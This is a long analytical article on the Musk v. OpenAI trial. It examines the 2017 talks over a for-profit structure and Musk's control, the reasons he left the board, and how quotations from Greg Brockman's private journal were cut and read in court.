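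Musk's description of the talks as "brainstorming" is hard to accept, because people who are brainstorming do not usually register a company. The same day, he told the jury that the other founders "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously" about the structure of the for-profit they were negotiating, in which he would have had control at first. He cannot easily complain that they broke an agreement and also say that there was nothing to agree on.

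His limits do not match the 2017 documents well either. Neither a cap on profits nor an end date appears in the published call notes or in his email about the board. He told the jury that a for-profit must not become the main thing, but on the call he raised no objection when Sutskever called the new company the main entity. He also testified that nobody can start something as a nonprofit "and turn it into a for profit", but he had proposed something close to that in September 2017. It seems more likely that he worked out these limits later, after seeing what OpenAI became, though he may have had them in mind in 2017 and not mentioned them in the messages that survive.

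On paper, OpenAI LP met Musk's stated limits better than his own plan did, since it had a controlling nonprofit and capped returns. Musk replies that the cap meant little. He told the court that whether he could accept a capped for-profit "depends on how high the cap is" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). A limit of more than $250 billion would hardly restrain anyone, and his lawyers called it "illusory". They also pointed to the transfer of staff and intellectual property out of the nonprofit. These are serious objections, and Musk can make them while admitting that he didn't oppose a for-profit in 2017.

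Musk's agreement in 2017 did not last. The plan he supported gave him initial control, and on 20 September he withdrew it and told the others either to leave or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. A donor who was willing to convert a charity under his own leadership has not agreed to let other people convert it on different terms 18 months later. If Altman and Brockman then assured him that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit while planning otherwise, those assurances were dishonest, even though he had earlier been enthusiastic about a B-corp.

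## Did Musk leave because he was refused control?

The dispute over control ended the for-profit talks in September 2017, but Musk stayed on OpenAI's board for another five months. In his surviving messages from those months, he complains mostly about money, management and Google. In December 2024, OpenAI wrote that when Musk "didn't get majority equity and full control, he walked away". In the January 2026 post, OpenAI explains his resignation differently, writing that by February 2018 he "had decided that OpenAI would not be able to raise sufficient funding".

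### Six weeks of bargaining

The founders bargained over the new company for about six weeks, from August to 20 September. Brockman told the jury about a meeting in August that began well. Musk had recently given Teslas to some OpenAI employees, and Sutskever had painted a picture of one to thank him. The talks then turned to a division of the shares that Musk disliked. Musk said "I decline," stood up and walked over so fast that Brockman thought Musk would hit him. Instead Musk picked up the painting and stormed out, saying he would withhold new funding until they had sorted things out, according to Cyprus Mail's *Musk wanted 80 billion to colonise Mars* (2026).

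By the end of the month Brockman and Sutskever were willing to let Musk run the company for a while. They talked it over with Zilis one weekend, and just after midnight on 28 August she sent Musk a list of seven questions they still had. They wanted to know how much control Musk needed at first and how long it would last, how much time he would spend on the company and on what, and how the shares would be split. They also wanted to raise far more than $100 million at the start, because they thought the data centre alone would cost that. Zilis's message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of the court emails on the discussion site LessWrong.

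Their only non-negotiable demand seemed to be an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with power spread more widely after the first two or three years whatever happened to the three of them. Zilis thought they would accept "near full control" by Musk in the meantime if he gave the company five to ten hours a week. They would also accept him giving less time if he had less control, but not if he had more. Brockman still leaned towards equal shares for the founders. Zilis disagreed, and guessed that he and Sutskever would settle for stakes a little larger than a tenth of Musk's.

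Seven minutes later Musk sent the "very annoying" reply that his lawyers submitted to the court. When read with the message he was answering, the reply is weak evidence that his donations depended on OpenAI staying a nonprofit. All seven questions in that message presuppose a new company, and most are about limits on Musk's power or the hours and shares he would give in return for it. None is about whether OpenAI should remain a nonprofit.

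### The shares, the board and the top job

Musk wanted more than half the shares. A text message of 4 September put his demand at 50 to 60 percent. OpenAI says Zilis wrote it, while *OpenAI Email Archives* attributes it to Brockman. OpenAI is probably right, because earlier in the exchange the same person refers to "your overrule provision", and a provision to overrule Musk had been Brockman and Sutskever's idea.

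The number is hardly in dispute. According to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, Musk told the jury that he had been sent a term sheet that would have given him 51 percent. Brockman remembered Musk arguing that his business experience had earned him a majority.

Musk set out his plan for the board in an email to Sutskever on 13 September. He would appoint four directors, and common stockholders would elect three, in practice Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Further seats would go to new investors and independent directors until the board had 12 or perhaps 16 members. Musk's four seats would give him 57 percent of the votes on a board of seven, a third on a board of 12 and a quarter, which he called his "min comfort level", on a board of 16.

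OpenAI quoted this email in December 2024 to show that Musk demanded "absolute control". It quoted his statement that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" and left out the rest of the sentence, "but this will change quickly". OpenAI printed the full email underneath, so readers could see the missing words, but it later accused Musk's lawyers of making this kind of cut. The January 2026 post refers to "full control" and "absolute control" and never mentions that Musk had promised to reduce his control.

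How much was the promise worth? Under Musk's plan nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could keep a newcomer out. Musk would have appointed four. His majority would therefore have shrunk only if his own appointees allowed it to, and the email has no date by which he had to give it up. The co-founders had asked for a guarantee two weeks earlier and he was offering them a forecast. (The rule would have protected them too, since their three votes could have stopped him from packing the board.)

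At trial both sides agreed that Musk wanted control at first, but they disagreed about whether he would have given it up. Musk said he wanted it only to make sure the company was "going in the right direction", and that after a year or two he would have been choosing four directors out of 12. He compared the plan to Tesla, where he once had a majority and now owns about 15 percent, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*. Brockman testified that Musk said he would decide for himself when to let go. Altman said that Musk promised to step back but would not sign a contract requiring it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman, who had worked with many startups, had seen that founders rarely give up power over a company that is doing well.

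Altman and Brockman are defendants with a lot to lose, and Brockman valued his own stake at almost $30 billion. Sutskever is a more useful witness here because he was not sued by Musk and helped remove Altman as chief executive in 2023, after accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever still testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial testimony*).

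The founders also had to choose a chief executive, and the only candidates were Musk and Altman. Brockman recalled that Musk seemed open to Altman at first but in the end said people "needed to know he was in charge" (Dworetzky and Harris, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). An email that Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk at the time, on 20 September, supports this account. They reminded him that he had given this reason for wanting the job and had also said he hated being a chief executive.

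### The emails of 20 September

Sutskever sent that email at 2:08 p.m. under the subject "Honest Thoughts", and it ended the negotiations. He and Brockman had been close to accepting Musk's terms. They wrote that while considering their "final commitment" the day before, they had realised they had made a mistake. They had been too worried about losing Musk or Altman to raise their real concerns, and success had seemed so unlikely that they had not thought seriously about what control of the company would mean for the world if it succeeded.

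Brockman and Sutskever objected that Musk's plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but his negotiating had convinced them that absolute control was extremely important to him. They expected him to keep it once the company made real progress, even if he did not intend to at the time. Musk had argued that their freedom to leave was their greatest power. They replied that a company on the verge of AGI would matter much more than any individual, so threatening to leave would give them little power. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Brockman and Sutskever shared that fear and thought it foolish to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead.

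They also told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him, that his stated reasons had changed, and that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment. They asked how AGI was connected to his political goals. They admitted that they had not pushed Musk on control because the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions. OpenAI published all of this in December 2024, but mentions only the objections to Musk in its own account of the break.

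The two men offered to give up their equity if that would keep Musk. But Brockman's private notes from the same month show that he was worried about his own share as well as who would control AGI. He wrote that accepting Musk's terms "nukes two things": their ability to choose and "the economics" (quoted in the January 2026 order that FindLaw published).

Nine minutes after Sutskever's email, Musk replied, "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He told the others they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding it until they had made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he would be a fool paying for them to create a startup. In a second message, he said he was not pressing them to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table".

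OpenAI says that it rejected Musk's terms and that negotiations ended when it refused him full control. The dispute over control did end them, but Brockman and Sutskever had not quite refused. They had asked for all four founders to meet that day and hoped to work through the problem. Musk ended the discussion as soon as they questioned his control.

Musk gave the jury another explanation. He thought the others had been "somewhat disingenuous" and really wanted a for-profit in which they owned as many of the shares as possible, Bloomberg reported. That is consistent with Brockman's note about the economics, but hard to reconcile with the email Musk was answering, in which Brockman and Sutskever had just offered to give up their shares.

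### Mars, the children and Autopilot

At the trial, witnesses supported two of the post's undocumented claims about these talks under oath.

Brockman testified that Musk "needed $80 billion to create a city" on Mars and meant to use his stake in OpenAI to pay for it. OpenAI had given the same account and figure sixteen months before the trial. In his notes of November 2017, in a passage about a talk with Zilis, Brockman wrote that Musk was not going to put his own money on the line or "give up on mars". None of this proves the exact figure, but Brockman probably did not invent the conversation years later.

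Altman testified that the co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company when he died. Bloomberg Government quotes Altman as saying that Musk replied "something like, 'I haven't thought about it a ton'", and added that maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman called this a "hair-raising moment". By Altman's account, it was an offhand answer to a question, though still an alarming one to people who were trying to find out when Musk's control would end. OpenAI's post says Musk "surprised us by talking about his children controlling AGI", which makes it sound like a plan he had brought to the meeting.

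There is less evidence for the Autopilot claim. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt brought up Musk's part in recruiting Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI to Tesla in 2017. He also showed the jury an email in which Musk told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had "no problem if you pitch people at OpenAI". Musk answered that people should be able to work where they want. This exchange supports the last part of OpenAI's story, that Karpathy moved to Tesla. Bloomberg's account of the cross-examination doesn't mention OpenAI researchers fixing Tesla's software, so the post is still the only source for that part.

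OpenAI misdated the "0% chance" in the post, but Musk held much the same opinion when he left. On 31 January 2018 he told the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

### Musk's conditions in October

Musk had told the others either to leave or to carry on with the nonprofit, and they said they would carry on. He did not resume his quarterly donations. OpenAI said in March 2024 that Reid Hoffman, later an OpenAI director, covered salaries and operations in the meantime.

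According to OpenAI, Zilis explained in early October what Musk wanted before he would regard the others as committed. Brockman described the same conditions in slightly more detail in testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra. The other founders had to promise to stay for two years and accept a non-solicitation agreement barring them from recruiting OpenAI's employees if they left. Musk would also appoint two more members of the nonprofit's board.

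The first two conditions explain what Musk probably meant in September by a commitment "to stay". He was afraid that his donations would pay to train a team that would then leave and start a company, and a donor with that fear might reasonably ask the key people not to leave. The request for two board seats was different, because Musk had already withdrawn his plan for a company under his control and was now asking for more power over the charity.

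Brockman and Sutskever turned down the conditions, as Brockman confirmed at trial. OpenAI says they doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money, and they noticed that Musk would remain free to start a competitor while they were tied to OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* describes how OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy cross-examined Zilis on the evidence that they had refused. Zilis called the end of the discussions a "weird halfway breakup". The others had accepted the nonprofit but were still interested in a for-profit, and the quarterly payments never resumed.

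The post places two other remarks in these weeks, Zilis's about a B-corp with Musk after six to nine months and his about a happy accident. Piedmont Exedra's report of her testimony contains neither. Zilis's remark would be awkward for Musk, since it would mean he had only postponed the for-profit.

### The Tesla proposal

Musk next proposed putting OpenAI inside Tesla. According to OpenAI, he offered an immediate budget of $1 billion that would grow exponentially. By early November the co-founders were looking for a way to keep OpenAI out of Tesla. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026) reports Zilis's testimony that Musk also considered offering Altman a seat on Tesla's board around the end of 2017. The seat may have been meant to make the merger more attractive to Altman.

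Brockman and Sutskever had already objected to using Tesla in September, when they were discussing a possible purchase of the chip startup Cerebras and expected Musk to buy it through Tesla. They wrote that Tesla owed its shareholders the highest return it could get, and that this duty was "not aligned with OpenAI's mission". Altman gave the jury a similar reason for resisting Musk's repeated attempts to have Tesla absorb OpenAI. OpenAI adds that its team did not want to work at Tesla.

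The proposal would have both solved the money problem and given Musk control, since he ran Tesla. It also undermines his argument that OpenAI had to remain a charity. Judge Gonzalez Rogers quoted his proposal as "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", but the phrase came from somebody else's email, which Musk forwarded in early February 2018 with the comment that it was "exactly right". The idea seems to have been for Tesla's profits to pay for OpenAI's research.

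### The coin offering and the warning of January 2018

Brockman and Sutskever spent the winter looking for money. One possibility was an initial coin offering (ICO), a sale of digital tokens. ICOs were popular at the time because a young organisation could raise large sums without selling shares. OpenAI's plan involved a for-profit subsidiary.

OpenAI says that in mid-January Musk congratulated the team on a successful fundraising round, agreed to the ICO and said they had solved the long-term funding problem. It has published nothing from Musk to confirm this. On 31 January he wrote that he had considered the idea "and will not support it", because it would destroy the credibility of everyone involved. He added that if something seems too good to be true, it is, and called the ICO an "unwise diversion". His message doesn't show whether he had changed his mind or had never been convinced.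 Brockman replied that the team's thinking had moved the same way.

The rest of Musk's email is the best surviving evidence of his state of mind three weeks before he resigned. He saw two paths, "a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla AI", and thought they might need both at once. Expanding OpenAI, he wrote, would take a large increase in "funds donated" and some highly credible new directors, because the current board was "very weak". He respected the others' abilities but was unhappy with their management, which was why he had found it hard to engage with OpenAI in recent months. He would do much more if they fixed the problems. Otherwise he would cut his involvement to "near zero" and publicly reduce his association with OpenAI, since he did not want people to think he had more influence there than he did.

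In this email of 31 January, the first path Musk named was a bigger OpenAI, which he still expected donors to fund. That helps his case. OpenAI's heading for the email in its December 2024 timeline stated that Musk saw certain failure "unless we merged into Tesla", but he wrote nothing like that in it. He narrowed the choice to Tesla only a few days after sending it, when he endorsed the "cash cow" email.

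Brockman replied the same evening in favour of expanding OpenAI. He suggested six possible directors and proposed growing the staff from about 100 at the end of 2018 to 900 two years later. He also said that Altman was working on a way to raise funds without a public offering and that they would be curious to hear what Musk thought of it.

### The farewell meeting

Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 and said goodbye to the staff at a meeting the same day. OpenAI says he told them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions a year, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla, the only organization he believed could raise that much. The judge noted that he agreed to "continue to donate and advise".

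At the meeting, Joshua Achiam, a young researcher who had joined as an intern the year before, told Musk in front of 50 or 60 colleagues that racing to build AGI at Tesla sounded unsafe and reckless. Musk "snapped and called me a jackass", Achiam testified in 2026. *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (爱范儿, 2026) recounts the exchange and says that two colleagues later gave Achiam a golden statuette of a donkey's hindquarters for being a "jackass for safety". His testimony supports OpenAI's claim that Musk spoke openly of building AGI at Tesla.

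Most of the others were not sorry to see Musk go. In November they had privately considered removing him from the board. According to Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco in *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*, Altman testified that Musk had "demotivated" important researchers by ranking their accomplishments, and that morale rose when he resigned. Brockman said he mainly felt relief.

### What Musk did next

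Musk kept his promise to donate, at least for the rent, which he paid until September 2020. He also stayed in touch through Zilis. She asked whether he wanted her to remain "close and friendly to keep information flowing" or to start distancing herself from the OpenAI founders, and he chose the first.

On 17 December 2018 Altman sent Musk an optimistic progress report. Altman was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, had enough money for about two years, and offered to talk about fundraising in person. "Sounds good," Musk replied. Nine days later, though, he compared OpenAI to Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, which Musk considered hopelessly behind SpaceX. He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He ended by saying he really hoped he was wrong.

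Musk did not tell Altman to find investors, but he is unlikely to have expected donors to give "billions per year". A year earlier, he had told Brockman that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw a target of $10 billion in total. When OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, he considered investing in it. He declined, but said he was "supportive in spirit", according to evidence that Eddy put to Zilis at the trial.

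### Which explanation fits?

In February 2018, OpenAI said publicly that Musk was leaving to avoid a future conflict of interest, because Tesla was becoming more focused on AI. There was a real conflict, since the two organisations wanted the same researchers. Eddy questioned Zilis about emails in which Musk considered hiring several of OpenAI's people for Tesla. But the conflict had existed at least since Karpathy left OpenAI for Tesla in 2017, and Musk stayed on the board then. His position became difficult once he had decided to build AGI at Tesla, which he said he did for financial reasons.

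Musk testified that trouble at his other companies, Tesla and SpaceX, was part of the reason he left the board. Tesla was close to going bankrupt, he said, and he was spending his nights at the factory. Tesla was struggling to build the Model 3 in large numbers at the time, so he was certainly busy. But he also offered OpenAI $1 billion of Tesla's money, which is odd if Tesla was nearly bankrupt. According to Brockman's notes, Musk had boasted in November 2017 that he could raise that sum for Tesla in a week. In his email of 31 January, he promised to do more for OpenAI if the others fixed it, which also suggests that he could still have found the time.

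The other part is distrust. Musk said he had begun to lose confidence in the team around 2017, and in September of that year he did worry that he was paying for somebody else's startup. But in January he complained about competence and resources, not honesty, and he kept paying the rent for two and a half years after he left. He also had a legal reason to describe his early distrust as mild, because the more clearly he suspected the others in 2018, the harder it would be to argue that he had sued in time. He told the jury that he did not conclude until late 2022 that they were betraying their promise.

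Musk's doubt about money is the best-supported explanation for his departure. He expressed it in November, in January, in early February and at the farewell meeting, and again the following December, when he had nothing left to gain by it. OpenAI's witnesses mostly agreed. Altman suggested that Musk had lost confidence in OpenAI and did not think it would succeed, and Brockman said Musk "gave up on OpenAI". Altman also blamed jealousy, which is harder to test. OpenAI also attributes the departure to doubt about money in the narrative part of its January 2026 post, so that post is more accurate on this point than its December 2024 post.

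Control still played a part in Musk's departure in February, but less directly. In January he was annoyed that people thought he had more influence over OpenAI than he did, and he chose to continue at a company he ran. If the others had accepted his terms in September, he would almost certainly have stayed, because he would have controlled a company that could raise money from investors. Their objection ruled that out, and over the next five months he decided that the remaining options were hopeless unless they involved Tesla.

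## Do the full notes change the meaning of the lines Musk quoted?

The fuller text changes the meaning of two of the four lines Musk's lawyers quoted from the November notes, and changes the other two much less. It shows that Brockman was looking for something truthful to tell Musk and thought it would be wrong to convert OpenAI without him. It also contains a sentence missing from the quoted parts of the filing, "the true answer is that we want him out", which is as damaging as anything the lawyers chose.

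### An entry written around a meeting

Brockman wrote the entry on 6 November 2017, partly before and partly after a meeting with Musk, according to Cohen's Wall Street Journal article from the second week of the trial, *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. By then Musk had stopped his quarterly donations and set conditions for resuming them, and Brockman and Sutskever had to decide what to tell him.

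Brockman plainly didn't write this entry for anyone else to read. The part OpenAI printed begins with a conversation between Altman, Sutskever and Brockman about Tesla and Musk's future role, followed by a note on a breakfast between Brockman and Sutskever. Brockman then works out what to say to Musk, worries about it, and recalls a talk with Zilis. In the middle of the worrying he types "policy gradients", the name of a machine-learning technique, with no explanation. After that, he records Musk's remarks at the meeting and his own thoughts about how it went.

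Brockman wrote the lines about "a lie" and about Musk's story before the meeting, and the "morally bankrupt" line after it. Musk's lawyers put all three in one paragraph, under the claim that Brockman "privately fretted about concealing their plans from Musk". The paragraph doesn't show that a meeting took place between the first two lines and the third, or that Brockman's mood had changed.

OpenAI reads the entry as a decision against accepting Musk's terms insincerely. Musk reads it as a record of people who already wanted a for-profit, knew he would object, concealed what they wanted, and let him go on believing in the nonprofit.

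| Words in Musk's filing | Nearby words the lawyers left out | OpenAI's reading | Musk's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "conclusion is we truly want the [for-profit] b-corp" | "it's not super clear how we get there" | A preference Musk knew about, held by two men who would also have accepted a well-funded nonprofit | A secret plan |
| "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" | "right now we have these concerns" | A reason not to make the promise | Anxiety about hiding the plan |
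| Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" | "just without him" | A warning of what would follow if they accepted his terms and then converted | An admission of dishonesty |
| "that'd be pretty morally bankrupt" | "definitely the best this meeting could have gone" | Something they decided not to do | Proof that they knew a conversion would be wrong |

### The wish for a B-corp

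Musk's lawyers introduced the B-corp line by telling the court that his co-founders "secretly had other plans". "Plans" is too strong a word. Brockman and Sutskever firmly wanted a B-corp, but Brockman wrote in his next two sentences that they also wanted to get back to work and that they didn't know how to get to a B-corp.

"Co-founders" is also too broad. The line appears under the heading "ilya and me breakfast", and the wish it records was Sutskever's and Brockman's, not Altman's. In the conversation recorded above it, Altman said he would prefer to keep Musk involved and did not want to "go to war". He seems to have had only weak views about the structure and cared more about keeping the other two happy and undistracted. He was willing to go along with a conversion, telling them that if they were not going to be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". The distinction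 matters because the lawsuit named Altman as a defendant but not Sutskever.

OpenAI uses the same conversation to show that the two men were flexible. In it, Sutskever said his preferences were "not set in stone" and that he could be "made happy in the non-profit world". But in the notes those remarks come before the breakfast, where he and Brockman concluded that they "truly" wanted the B-corp. If Brockman wrote the notes in order, their preference for the B-corp had become firmer by then.

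Musk's lawyers left out a ranked list from the same entry that is better evidence for OpenAI. Brockman put a "b-corp w/ appropriate control structure" first, a "non-profit w/ lots of funding" second, and quitting to do "our own thing" third. He also wrote that they "would have preferred the b-corp" but would rather have the nonprofit than Tesla. So the nonprofit was a real option for them, and "would have preferred" sounds as if Brockman thought the B-corp might no longer be possible. Still, they would accept a nonprofit only if it had a lot of money, and they doubted that it could raise enough.

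OpenAI says that Brockman and Sutskever shared their thinking with Musk and his key staff, and the notes partly support this. Zilis, Musk's go-between, understood how hard it would be to fund the nonprofit, since Brockman recorded her asking how he was going to "raise the billions in the non-profit". But she could have understood that without knowing that Brockman and Sutskever still wanted to convert the nonprofit. And if Musk had known that they did, Brockman would have had no reason to write, in the same entry, that they had not been honest with him about it.

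### The promise that could become "a lie"

The lawyers' quotations distort this passage more than any other. They quoted Brockman's statement that he could not say "we are committed to the non-profit", along with his reason, as evidence that he was worried about concealment. They left out the next paragraph, where he drafted what he and Sutskever could say instead: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape".

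He then sketched the argument that OpenAI might be in a "totally diff world" once it had results from its robot hand and the full five-a-side version of Dota, that it needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that more money would not make it move faster for now. In the full paragraph, Brockman refuses to make a promise because he might break it, and looks for a statement that would be true, which is close to the opposite of what the filing described.

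OpenAI adds that "committed" referred to Musk's terms. The text it printed includes none of those terms, so this part of its reading depends on later accounts of what Musk wanted in October. The reading is still reasonable, because Musk had demanded a "firm commitment" in his email of 20 September.

The two men told Musk at the meeting that they wanted "more results in the non-profit" and would raise funds there, according to Brockman's own record, which Judge Gonzalez Rogers quotes in the January ruling published by FindLaw. OpenAI's extract does not contain this line. It probably belongs in the passage that OpenAI replaced with an ellipsis, because the text resumes with Musk answering, "ok. fundraising is super hard".

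The line matches the half of the draft about fundraising but leaves out the "concerns" and the B-corp. Musk did learn how large the fundraising problem was, since, according to the notes, he predicted how donors would react to a $10 billion target. He also told the two men that he had not expected to provide 70 percent of the cash contributions. But a donor who hears that his partners want to raise money for the nonprofit would not guess that they had just concluded they truly wanted something else.

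Altman and Brockman had also reassured Musk in September. The day after Musk's ultimatum, Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and Brockman wrote to Zilis that he would "like to continue with" it. The judge describes these messages as reaffirming their commitment to the nonprofit, but neither man used the word "commitment" in the phrases she quotes. The difference mattered to Brockman, who in November still treated a statement of commitment as something he could not honestly make.

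The judge also shortened the "lie" sentence when she discussed the fraud claim. In the passage that ChatGPT Is Eating the World reproduced, she wrote that Brockman could not call himself committed because that would be "a lie", but she left out his condition about doing a B-corp three months later. She had quoted the whole sentence earlier in the order. Without the condition, Brockman appears to think that a statement of commitment would be false when he made it. He wrote, however, that converting soon afterwards would prove it false.

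### "Just without him"

In the notes, Brockman imagined a "very nasty fight" if he and Sutskever turned OpenAI into a for-profit. He wrote that Musk's story would "correctly" be that they "weren't honest with him in the end". What they had not been honest about was "still wanting to do the for profit just without him". Musk's lawyers left out "just without him" and ended the quotation at "for profit", with a full stop and no ellipsis.

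The missing words change what Musk did not know. Without them, he looks like a donor from whom the others had hidden any interest in a for-profit. With them, it is clear that he knew they had wanted one, as he could hardly fail to, having negotiated over it until September. The hidden part was that they wanted it still, and that the new version left him out. (The lawyers kept the word "still", so a careful reader could have worked out some of this from the shortened quotation.)

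The cut is misleading, but more because it hides Musk's own part in the for-profit plan than because it exaggerates anyone's dishonesty. If anything, a co-chair and main donor would most want to know that he was being left out. Gonzalez Rogers quoted the sentence with its last three words and still thought a jury could find an intent to deceive. The words were also known at trial, and Local News Matters gives the full ending in its report of Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, questioning Brockman on 4 May.

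OpenAI can make a better argument from the tense. Brockman was writing about a fight that would happen only if they converted, so he may have been predicting how their conduct would look afterwards, and giving himself a reason to avoid it. That fits the rest of the entry, where he keeps considering options and recoiling from them. But the word "correctly" is hard to explain away, because he was writing that Musk would be right to accuse them of dishonesty. On the most natural reading, Brockman knew that he and Sutskever had a wish they had not disclosed, and that Musk would have a fair complaint if they acted on it.

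The sentence about wanting Musk out strengthens that reading. Brockman had just settled what the "statement must be". A few lines later he wrote that he was "not feeling so great about all of this" and that the "true answer" was that they wanted Musk gone. Even if every word of the statement for Musk was accurate, it would still leave out the main thing, which Brockman kept to himself.

This is the best line for Musk in the entry, and his lawyers did not use it in the passages that OpenAI reproduced. OpenAI printed it and argued that Musk's insistence on absolute control had blocked every structure for raising capital, an obstacle his departure would have removed. That may well be why they wanted him out, but it does not explain why they didn't tell him. The judge had quoted the sentence the day before OpenAI printed it, so printing it was not especially candid.

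### Stealing the nonprofit

Brockman wrote the "morally bankrupt" line after he had met Musk, when he was in a much better mood. Musk doubted that Brockman and Sutskever could raise the money but had been "super supportive of us trying". He offered to give new donors fancy titles and to reduce his own, and said he wanted to learn from them if they succeeded. Brockman thought the meeting could not have gone better. He and Sutskever now had a goal, and he thought that reaching it would mean they had outperformed Musk at something Musk was great at. If they failed, they would "deal with it then".

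Brockman then added "another realization", that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". By stealing he meant "to convert to a b-corp without him", which he called "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers quoted this accurately, apart from replacing "him" with Musk's name, but they offered it as an example of Brockman worrying about concealment. The passage has nothing to do with concealment. Brockman was deciding, shortly after a friendly meeting with Musk, that converting without him would be wrong.

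Sutskever had similar moral doubts, which the lawyers also omitted. According to the same entry, he felt that "we morally should not be kicking elon out" and that they should try to make the nonprofit work and persuade Musk to stay. These passages show two people persuading themselves not to push Musk out, so they are poor evidence of a settled scheme to cheat him in November 2017.

Musk can also use the line without showing that there was a scheme in 2017. Sixteen months later, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary without him. If that was the act Brockman had described, he had condemned it in advance. Whether it was the same act depends on what "without him" meant, which Brockman had to explain in court.

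### Brockman's explanation in court

Musk's lawyers had questioned Brockman at his deposition about passages from the journal. Gonzalez Rogers cites the deposition beside the B-corp line but quotes no explanation from him. The jury heard his explanations on 4 and 5 May 2026.

He told them that he had kept the journal since 2010 and that it contained disorganised jottings that sometimes contradicted each other, as Lopatto and Lawler (2026) reported in The Verge's live coverage. He called his style "chain of thought", the term for the step-by-step reasoning that AI models write out. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whom he had written for, he answered, "Myself." He said it was "very painful" to see the entries in court, but he was not ashamed of anything in them.

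The description is believable because in the November entry, on a single day, Brockman really wants the B-corp, prefers the nonprofit to Tesla, wants Musk out and is delighted with Musk's support. That is a good reason not to treat any single line as a decision. But Brockman was writing only for himself and had little reason to misstate what he wanted, so the journal's privacy makes the lines that reflect badly on him more credible, as well as those that reflect well on him.

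When Molo pressed him on the moral language, Brockman denied that the line about stealing the nonprofit contradicted his commitment to OpenAI's mission. He thought he had meant that converting would help the mission, but that anyone who did it would find it "hard to look at yourself in the mirror", according to Luciano-Adams in *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he said he had been referring to the idea of voting Musk off the board. He and Sutskever had decided against it because, although it felt right for the mission, it felt wrong personally.

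When Molo got another turn, he asked whether any texts or emails discussed removing Musk from the board, then accused Brockman of making up the explanation for use at the trial. OpenAI's lawyer replied with two more sentences from the same entry. One was "real decision is fire Elon", and in the other Brockman wrote that they seemed "converged on the 'fire Elon' route". Lopatto and Field (2026) called Molo's question misleading and concluded that Brockman was telling the truth about having considered removing Musk.

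The 2017 notes show that removing Musk was being considered, and Sutskever's objection to "kicking elon out" would make no sense otherwise. Molo's accusation failed because he asked only about texts and emails, when the evidence was in the journal he was holding.

The explanation still covers only half of what Brockman wrote. He defined stealing the nonprofit as converting to a B-corp without Musk, and removing Musk from the board would have been a step towards that. OpenAI's January post describes the wrong a little differently, as accepting Musk's terms and then creating a for-profit "without his approval". Because Musk resigned, OpenAI never committed the wrong if it was forcing him out, but his resignation does not settle the matter if the wrong was converting without his agreement. The notes fit both versions, and Brockman may not have separated them at the time.

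The two new sentences help Brockman's credibility by supporting his account of what "steal" meant. They also hurt him, because they show that "we want him out" was more than a passing mood. At some point in the entry, he and at least one other person seemed to have agreed on it.

The surrounding text changed how one reporter read a line Musk quoted. On 4 May, when Molo was choosing the extracts, Elizabeth Lopatto wrote in The Verge that the journal entries made Brockman look unreliable and that his quibbling over Molo's wording did not help him recover. The next day, after hearing about the plan to remove Musk, she found that the line about stealing the nonprofit "read really differently". Her reaction carries some weight because she was sceptical and thought Brockman might well be motivated by profit, but it doesn't show what the jury thought.

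Brockman's two days of testimony also gave the post's Autopilot story sworn support it had lacked. He said that he and three colleagues had worked on Tesla's self-driving software for several months at Musk's request. He also said that Musk gave OpenAI a "zero percent chance" when he left, which supports the date in the post despite the later email.

### Six days later

Molo used the November notes most effectively when he compared them with a later entry by Brockman. Six days after telling Musk that they wanted more results in the nonprofit and meant to raise funds there, Brockman wrote that "we've been thinking that maybe we should flip to a for profit". The judge notes that he put this under the heading "our plan". In the same entry, he wrote about how attractive the money would be.

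Brockman testified that the passage expressed frustration and was not a plan. When Molo asked whether he had rehearsed that answer, Brockman said no, according to AIChief's *His story will correctly be that we weren’t honest with him*, which reposts The Verge's report. The heading makes his explanation hard to accept in full, though "maybe" suggests he had not decided. The entry also weakens OpenAI's strongest point from the meeting with Musk, which is Brockman's evident enthusiasm for fundraising afterwards. He was probably sincere on 6 November, but within a week he was thinking about a for-profit again.

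Brockman also testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). The November notes support him. He wrote that he could not say he was committed to this, and there is no record that he later did. Musk never resumed the quarterly payments, which also suggests he knew he had not received the commitment he had asked for.

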